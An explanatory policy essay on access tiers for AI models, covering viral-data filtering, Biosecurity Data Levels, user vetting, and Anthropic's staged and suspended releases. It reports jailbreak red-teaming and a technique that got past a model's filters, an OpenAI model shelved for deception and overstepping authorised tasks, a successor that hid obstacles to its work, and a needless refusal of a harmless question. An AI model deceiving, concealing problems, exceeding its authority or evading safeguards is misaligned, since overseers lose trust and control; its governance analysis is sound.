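The developers of two other well-known models tried to make the weights safer to share. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through a programming interface and has openly released a smaller version. It removed a large set of viral proteins from the smaller version's training data. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants) out of the training data for Evo 2, its open-weights model of genomes.

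The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited excluding viral data from training to justify releasing weights. Early evidence suggested that the exclusion had some effect. ESM3's open version became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but lost little performance elsewhere. Evo 2 did poorly on similar tasks for viruses that infect humans, but nobody has trained a version that includes those viruses, so it is unclear how much of the weakness is due to excluding them.

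Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report the best measurements in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained versions of an older protein model, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. One test compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory results, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

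| Increase in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Trained without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

As the models grew, those trained without viral data improved only 36% as much on viral proteins as those trained with it (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but almost exactly as much on other proteins. In the largest model, excluding viral data lowered the average correlation across 31 sets of viral measurements by 0.124. The drop was statistically significant only in the two largest models. Exclusion therefore seems to have a larger effect in larger models, which is encouraging for its use on future ones.

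Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and Maiwald and colleagues could not be confident of a loss in any other family. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained without viruses is equally weak on all of them. Excluding viruses from the training data is also not a durable safeguard, because people who have the model's weights can reverse nearly all of the effect.

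Where excluding viral data works, it also makes the model less useful for designing vaccines and treatments. With tiered access, a developer could avoid this loss for vetted users by giving them a version trained on the viral data and releasing another version trained without it.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Excluding dangerous data also works only if every developer does it. More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal for controls after a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed applying controls to the data before AI developers can get them. Its twelve authors include Michael Imperiale, who served on the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, and Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the secrecy of the federal review panel.

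*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). They are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
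| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in families likely to infect people | Approval of the use, inside a secure research environment |
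| BDL-4 | How variants become more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, inside a secure research environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data, and only checked results leave. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that nobody be allowed to take away the raw weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data in such an environment.

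The rules would cover only newly created data, since copies of existing public datasets are already widespread. A scientist would classify the data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would check the classification within a guaranteed time, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Congress would create a Pathogen Data Board, with members from AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the rules and review the most worrying kinds of experiment.

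Bloomfield and colleagues propose these arrangements in response to problems with earlier oversight. NIH committees sometimes took months to decide who could see genetic data, and scientists had little chance of overturning a refusal. Rules on dual-use research applied only to institutions that received federal money, and NIH often oversaw research it had funded. The BDL rules would also bind private companies, and a neutral body would enforce them. By contrast, the July 2026 policy on dangerous biology applies mainly to federally funded work and gives scientists no right of appeal.

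The definitions are less of an advance. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective judgment, and they criticise earlier policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with "reasonably anticipated". They leave the board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, kinds of data and quantities. Federal agencies have struggled to produce such guidance on time.

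The scheme also assumes that models cannot easily predict a virus's behaviour from sequences alone, so the higher levels concentrate on data that link its genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that some models already use only sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive. If that approach works broadly, the dangerous information may lie in data that the scheme treats as low-risk, and they say they would have to revise the levels.

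### Knowing the customer

Both plans need someone to decide which users to trust. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) would give most of that job to the users' employers. They borrow from money-laundering rules that require banks to know who their customers are and to watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that nobody can reliably tell from a protein's sequence whether it is dangerous, so a model's host should pay more attention to who is using the model.

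Their scheme has three tiers, and each user passes through all of them:

1. The researcher applies through an institution that the host trusts. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and purpose, checks government lists of barred people and organisations, and vouches for the request.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. A person reviews anything that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Virus-like proteins are normal for someone developing a flu vaccine, but they would raise questions about someone who had said she was studying mitochondria, the structures that power cells.
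3. The host watches behaviour over months for patterns that no single request would show. People make any decision to suspend a user.

A user who breaks the rules loses access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such users can lose it too. Hosts would share a list of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that they could not simply move to another host. Hosts could adopt these rules immediately through their terms of service, without a new law.

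The plan puts little burden on hosts but adds work for universities, whose biosafety officers complained in Reno that the government kept giving them duties without funding. The penalties may also backfire, because a university that discovers misuse by one of its scientists might keep quiet if reporting it could end access for all the others. A mistaken entry on a shared list could shut a scientist out everywhere, yet Feldman and colleagues let each host decide whether to allow appeals.

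### Life scientists and general-purpose models

Biologists also use general-purpose language models, whose filters can block legitimate work. Anthropic loosened the filters on Claude Fable 5, but the loosened filters still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology. A vaccine researcher in one of those fields needs a way to prove her identity.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, lists privileged access to the leading models among its proposed priorities. Such access could follow NTI's third level, with a check on the person's identity, scientific background and reason for requesting access. It would probably also need to be limited by subject. A general-purpose model can help with every stage of a project, so approval for one kind of experiment shouldn't remove every biological filter.

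It is hard to say how far developers have gone in this direction. Epoch AI found access restrictions on 62% of the leading language models that had any safeguard, but it doesn't report how many of the developers of these models have special terms for biologists.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about newer organisations and about scientists in the Global South, who may have a good reason to use a tool but lack an institutional email address that a host recognises. The problem is worse under Feldman and colleagues' plan, in which hosts may look for a biosafety committee or federally funded research when deciding which institutions to trust.

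Carter and Butchello want flexible criteria, and some of their interviewees asked for human reviewers and free or cheap access. They also argue that hosting models can widen access, because a laboratory without powerful computers or the staff to run a model gains little from downloading it. Feldman and colleagues would let institutions sponsor outsiders. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a secure environment that small laboratories could use, with fees covering its running costs.

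These answers work only if someone pays for hosting, which costs money for as long as people use the model, while posting the weights costs almost nothing. Small organisations told Carter and Butchello about legal fees and the staff time needed to check each user, while national laboratories had little difficulty with either. But foreign scientists might not trust an American national laboratory as a host. One interviewee said some researchers may be afraid to identify themselves at all, because their interests could lose them funding or expose them to intimidation.

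Managed access could still leave some scientists better off. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes it for American biological data partly because the data are now scattered among collections that don't work together.

### Replication and careers

Other scientists can't properly check a model they can't run. Most journals and many funders require open data and tools, and several organisations told Carter and Butchello about negotiating with publishers over what to release. One model simulates how a disease would spread through the American population. Its developers let only federal agencies see its results and have found few journals that will publish work based on it.

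Carter and Butchello argue that hosts should accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access, even to the full model. IBBIS already gives vetted applicants the data behind a published paper in a similar way. The secure environments proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues would also let a second team rerun an analysis, but someone else would control the environment.

Career incentives are a harder problem. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees points out that the committees took years to start rewarding openly released code and weights. Most still wouldn't count a managed release as a contribution. Universities build most biological models, so a young scientist who followed NTI's advice would pay for hosting and get less credit. Funders could change this more easily than developers can, for instance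 by giving a well-run hosted model the same credit as an open release when they judge grant applications.

### Tools that are already open

Restricting a new model achieves little if an attacker can download one that is just as good. The eight open tools that RAND rated red can no longer be recalled.

The same is true of general-purpose models. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, September 2026) reported a test that used one routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weights models answered. An expert gave the best open-model answers 85% and Opus 5's 75%, though there was only one grader and the top-scoring open models ran at a higher effort setting. Because the question was harmless, the refusal only sent a legitimate user to another model.

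The proposers mostly reply that future releases matter more than past ones. Leading tools are replaced quickly, as the age of RAND's 57 tools suggests, so controls on new models would cover more of the field each year. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly rely on data being hard to produce. Computing and code are now easy to get, but measuring how thousands of mutations change a virus still takes a skilled laboratory. Feldman and colleagues concede that their scheme can't control a model running on someone's own computer, and suggest using funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable biological models on hosted servers.

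Scientists also have good reasons to keep releasing data openly. *Epidemic preparedness boost with new AI-generated knowledge on virus proteins*, from the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, describes open AlphaFold predictions of how proteins interact in 2,800 human-infecting viruses and their relatives. The partners, who include Google DeepMind, released the predictions to help researchers and drug developers prepare for epidemics. Predicted structures of viral proteins count as BDL-1 data under the proposed rules, so a similar release would have to go through managed access.

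### Identity is easier to check than intent

A passport does not show what its holder plans to do, and even identity can be hard to establish online. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed. In each, someone concealed which country they were in and tried to get Claude's help with making a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Requiring a call or an official document would make this harder, but a government could still set up a front company with real staff and a plausible website.

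Many risky users also have no bad intent. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes a grey zone of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly equipped laboratories that may handle dangerous materials without proper safety procedures. Most of them would pass a background check but could still cause an accident.

Monitoring users' behaviour helps, but attackers are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a host has 10,000 users, one of whom is an attacker, and its software flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users. It will flag about 100 honest people, and each flagged user will have less than a 1% chance of being the attacker. A person can review 100 cases, which is why Feldman and colleagues insist on human decisions. Cutting those users off automatically would do far more harm to science than to attackers.

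Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-funded state or a careful insider could get past vetting. Their main claim is that vetting would deter people acting alone and make misuse easier to trace. That is a reasonable aim for tools whose users need a laboratory to do any damage, because laboratory work usually involves colleagues, suppliers and records.

### The first weeks of an outbreak

Chinese scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using it within weeks. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same University of Virginia academic suggests that much of the research that followed, such as studies of how mutations affect how well the virus binds to human cells, would have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

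Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and propose lifting restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how large the COVID-19 outbreak would become, so a panel would have had to decide without that evidence. The critic supports the scheme in general but asks for an exception that can be applied without long deliberation.

One option is to reverse the default and keep data on a newly discovered human pathogen open for a fixed period, say 90 days, unless the board votes to restrict them. A slow decision would then delay the restriction, not vaccine development. But the board could not recall anything published in those 90 days, so it would still need the power to immediately restrict the rare dataset that shows how to make the pathogen more dangerous.

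## Staged release of general-purpose models

The access tiers for biological models are mostly still proposals, but developers have been releasing general-purpose language models in stages since 2019. A stage is useful if the developer learns something from it before starting the next. Outsiders can check whether this happened only if the developer said beforehand what it was looking for, and developers have usually explained their stages afterwards.

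### GPT-2, one size at a time

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs, often coherently. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It had trained the model in four sizes and at first released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

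In May the company listed what it was watching between releases: how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon other groups were likely to build a copy, whether anyone was misusing the model, and how much demand there was for harmless uses. The list was sensible but set no thresholds, so nobody could have said in May which finding would stop the August release. The company also gave the larger versions to a few research groups before releasing them to the public.

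OpenAI published its findings with the November release and in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model's text was therefore only slightly more convincing than the August version's, which was a good reason to release it. A group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on by itself. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

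On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, posted their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. They had followed OpenAI's published description and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could then download a similar model during the last eleven weeks of OpenAI's delay, so the decision whether to release the original mattered less than it had in February.

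The delay gave researchers some months to study detection and misuse before a full-size model was public. But OpenAI released the weights at every step, so it could not withdraw a version once it was out. If misuse of the May version had come to light in June, the company could have cancelled the August release, but the May version would have stayed in circulation.

### Solaiman's scale

Solaiman later moved to Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she described six ways to release a model, from closed to open.

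| Release | What outsiders get | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may publish a paper | Google's PaLM |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Access for their own programs, through the developer's servers | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything needed to rebuild the model | Meta's OPT |
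| Fully open | The weights, the code and details of the training data | BLOOM, by a large group of volunteer researchers |

More open release lets more people examine and adapt a model but gives the developer less control over the risks. Solaiman found that large companies had tended to keep their most powerful models closed, while groups founded on the principle of openness released theirs.

The second row is a little out of place, since staged release is a way of moving between the other rows. The scale also describes what people receive but not who they are. In 2026 Anthropic offered one model to two groups of users through the same servers, with different filters for each group. Both offers fall in the same row of the table, though one was far more dangerous if malicious users gained access.

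### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. In tests, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in an older version of Firefox into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

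On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer the model to the public, and instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026), about 150 organisations received the preview.

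In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, software developer Willison (2026) acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity, but concludes that the caution was justified. Some of his evidence came from outside Anthropic. Maintainers of Linux and curl, two widely used software projects, had recently seen AI-written reports of security flaws change from obvious rubbish into real findings. Willison also traced the repair of a flaw that Anthropic said it had found in the OpenBSD operating system, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

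Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its assessment under that policy had found that catastrophic risks were low, and it believed the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. Anthropic used its own judgment to hold the model back, mainly because of the model's hacking ability. The decision reflects well on that judgment, but a company with different managers, or under more pressure from a competitor, could have released the same model without breaking the policy.

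Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but wanted eventually to offer models of that class to everyone. It first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it intended to try them on a less dangerous Opus model. This was a real condition, set in advance, but it did not include a measure of success or an outside judge to decide whether it had been met.

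Anthropic could not tell from the partners' experience whether the condition had been met. It had picked organisations that were unlikely to attack anyone, so their good behaviour was little evidence of how the public would behave. The first stage gave defenders time to repair their software, but Anthropic had to ask people to attack the safeguards to get evidence about the next stage.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

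In the next stage, nine weeks later on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 became available to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had classifiers to detect hacking, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, the method the Stanford group had used to make Alpaca. When a classifier was triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user was told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

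Mythos 5 lacked the filter on hacking. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version with the hacking filter but without the biology and chemistry filter. This is a sensible way to divide a general-purpose model, because a virologist's credentials are no reason to give her help with hacking. The company also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

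The evidence for the release came mostly from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They looked for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get round its safeguards, and above all for a "universal" jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful tasks. A public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Another tester sent Fable harmful requests, with and without 30 known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing.

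Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and said that preventing every jailbreak was probably impossible. The condition set in April gave outsiders no way to dispute that judgment. If a government tester makes progress in a brief trial, it is reasonable either to give the tester another month or to release the model and watch it closely. A rule fixed in April, such as requiring named outside groups to test for a minimum number of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, would at least have settled which to do.

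Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had moved, in under three months, from a model for which no safeguards were good enough to a public version. Some of the staging had nothing to do with safety. Because Anthropic was unsure it had enough computers to meet demand, it included Fable in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra.

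### The order of 12 June

Fable had been public for three days when Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside the United States or abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Lawyers still dispute whether the department had the power to issue the order.

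The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws that its filters should have stopped it from discussing. Accounts differ on how serious this was. The law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), relays press reports that the method gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including the discovery of unknown flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a few minor flaws that were already known.

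Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave more detail on 30 June. Anthropic had found that weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

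The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the company objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company argued that no leading developer could release anything under that standard, but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

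Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic had been in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon since February over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you.

Neither Anthropic nor officials had said beforehand what would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic had announced a condition for the general release of Mythos-class models but none for returning one to limited access. If it had promised, for example, to restrict security work to known users after a serious jailbreak, officials could have asked for that. Instead, the order ended all access to a model that had been open to everyone, partly because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart.

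### What changed before access returned

On 26 June a second letter from the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but it did not cover Fable. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense given that the government knew who would be using it. The department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public could use it again from 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

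In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company already set its filters to stop many requests that were probably innocent, so that a jailbreak would usually unlock only requests within this safety margin. It believed Amazon's technique had unlocked only requests of this kind. By Anthropic's own account, then, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often and added very little safety.

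The company also made promises to the government:

- early access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release
- prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research

It is unclear which of these changes secured the model's return. Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If they thought so of the old ones, the new classifier can't fully explain the model's return. Anthropic does not mention any test that Fable had to pass, and the promises may have mattered at least as much as the classifier.

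Once Fable was back, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, written with advice from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and combines four scores:

| Score | A jailbreak scores higher if |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | it takes an attacker further beyond the tools already available |
| Breadth | it works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes little effort or skill to turn into an attack |
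| Discoverability | attackers can easily find or obtain it |

A technique that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was right, Amazon's technique would have scored 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it, which usefully protects against a developer that wants to play down bad news.

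A jailbreak's score depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious that month, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

This is the closest any developer has come to publishing a test for moving a model down a tier. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks, but the draft does not set the severity level at which a developer should limit a model to vetted users or withdraw it, which was the question in dispute in June.

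### OpenAI's partners and a model it shelved

OpenAI also released its next models to partners first that summer. In a 26 June announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had disclosed to officials. It called this a short-term step and expected broader access "in the coming weeks".

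That announcement gave a rough date instead of a condition. A rough date gives customers something to plan around, but it is little evidence of safety, since a few weeks will pass whether or not the partners find anything wrong. The announcement also came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, so there was probably some pressure to comply with the "request".

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

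Partner access would have been a poor solution to this problem. Vetting keeps out malicious users, but a model that deceives people will deceive an honest hospital as readily as a criminal, and a trusted partner may give it access to more important systems. A small trial can still help find such faults, but only if the users know what to look for and keep the model away from anything important.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles blocking its work. Evidently a model can get worse in some respects and still meet the standard, so an outsider would need to know the pass mark for each test to judge either decision. OpenAI says in *Managing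 frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

### Fable and Mythos today

Anthropic has kept the split between general and restricted release that it introduced in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September the company released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. It released the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for biomedical research.

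Letting people apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation matters most to those the company would never have thought to invite. In July Anthropic said it would block the riskier kinds of legitimate security work on Fable, such as testing a client's defences by breaking into them, until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". The verification programmes serve that purpose through Mythos, while Fable's filters remain in place.

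The table sets out what moved each model and whether the developer or the government had said so beforehand.

| Step | What prompted it | Stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, larger sizes, 2019 | Little sign of misuse; copies by others | The factors, but no thresholds |
| Mythos Preview to partners, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | No, and company policy did not require it |
| Fable 5 to the public, 9 June | Red-teaming of new safeguards | In general terms, with no measure |
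| Both models off, 12 June | A report of a jailbreak | No |
| Mythos 5 back for some partners, 26 June | Government approval of known users | No |
| Fable 5 back, 1 July | A new classifier, and talks with the government | No |
| OpenAI's models to partners, 26 June | A government request | A rough date for wider access, but no test |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September | Poor results in alignment tests | The company says it had standards |

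OpenAI gave at least loose conditions for its planned release of GPT-2's larger sizes, and Anthropic did the same for a public Mythos-class model. But nobody had said beforehand what would lead to a model's suspension or what would bring it back. American biology policy is better in this respect. Scientists know before they start a project that if it turns out to be DGOF research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. AI developers could write a similar rule for released models, and they have less excuse not to, because switching off a hosted model is much easier than undoing a laboratory experiment.

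### The step that nobody can take back

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June could not have shut off access to the model. Anthropic also could not have added a classifier or counted how many people were using Amazon's technique.

In 2024, the American government considered whether to restrict the release of model weights to the public. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, drew on 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence of the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

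Monitoring is a reasonable response to uncertainty when a mistake can be corrected. But NTIA acknowledged that with open weights, the evidence to justify a restriction might appear only after somebody had developed or released a model with the dangerous ability. By then people could have copied the weights anywhere. Mistral, a French developer, had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

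The advice can still work if closed models reach dangerous abilities first, because the government can test them and prepare before open models catch up. NTIA therefore wanted officials to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The best open models are now some months behind, so a government that starts writing rules when it sees a worrying closed model has little time to finish them.

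### The case for openness

June's events also gave supporters of open weights one of their best arguments. Customers who had built their work around Fable lost access to it on a Friday evening because of a letter addressed to someone else. If Anthropic's tests were right, the fault that prompted the letter gave attackers nothing new. No official can cut off a hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. The lesson was plainer for people outside the United States, because the order specifically targeted foreigners. France already sees Mistral's open models as a way to depend less on other countries.

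Open models have other benefits that hosted models can't easily match. A hospital or bank can use a downloaded model without sending confidential records to the developer. A university can retrain one to work in a language that no large company supports. Researchers who study how models work internally need the weights, and GPT-2 became a standard subject for such work because anyone could download its weights. Open weights also spread control over an important technology among more people. With closed models, a few companies, and any government that can pressure them, decide who may use which models.

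There is also a safety argument for wider access. Security specialists have long held that openness about flaws helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can fix the flaws they know about. Glasswing reached about 150 organisations, but much of the world's software depends on small projects that one or two volunteers maintain in their spare time. Vetting can exclude these volunteers, just as it can exclude scientists at small laboratories.

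The disaster that critics fear has not happened so far. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for restrictions on the most capable open models but concedes that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of one. It warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is surely some evidence about the models of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about a model that can break into an operating system by itself.

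Most of these benefits don't depend on having the newest model. A hospital can keep its data private using last year's weights, and a small country can use them to run a model nobody can switch off. The added danger comes mainly from models that can do something no freely available tool can do yet. This is a good reason to delay opening the strongest models, but not to keep them closed forever. The delay would most hurt researchers who study the most advanced models and small software projects facing attackers who have found another way to get one. Those two groups have the best claim to early vetted access.

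### Testing the version an attacker would make

A developer that releases a model's weights has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, so testing the model as released is not enough. OpenAI tried a stricter method before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weights language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues describe it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might, and compared the result with existing models.

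The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" level of risk in both fields. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release.

The method measures the right thing, which is what the developer would be giving away, and it can be used before release, which is irreversible. But it gives only a lower limit on the danger. Other people will have years to work on the model, compared with the few months OpenAI's team had, and they may try ideas the team didn't think of or connect the model to tools that didn't exist when the team tested it. A developer that finds its modified model just below a threshold should probably treat it as above.

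### Tiers for weights

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model's weights only in proportion to the evidence that it is safe. Most models would stay freely available. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, developers would let only approved researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as the UK Biobank approve their users. Others could work with the model in a protected environment without holding the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

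National AI safety institutes would work out the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues think common standards are necessary because companies now make opposite decisions about similar models. In 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while the Chinese company DeepSeek posted the weights of R1, which scored higher on tests of general ability. They acknowledge that general ability isn't the same as skill with weapons, but it is uncomfortable that one company's caution can make so little difference when another releases a similar model.

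Downloads for approved researchers are the weakest part of the plan. In February 2023, Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. One leaked copy of a model's weights amounts to a public release, whereas a leak of one user's copy of a medical database may do only limited damage. For a model that would be dangerous if public, the protected environment is safer, though less convenient for researchers.

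The proposal gives no numbers for its thresholds, but a developer could set its own without waiting for an institute to do so. When it first offers a model through its servers, it could announce that it will release the weights after a year of public use if a deliberately modified copy is no more dangerous than existing open models. Outsiders could then hold it to both the schedule and the safety condition. One drawback is that the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone else.

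## Who is covered and what enforces the rules

A scientist who breaks the American rules on dual-use research can lose her grant, and probably her laboratory with it. The threat works because universities depend on federal money, and it has little effect on anyone who takes none. AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a government that wants to influence their releases needs some other form of leverage.

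### Rules written into the grant

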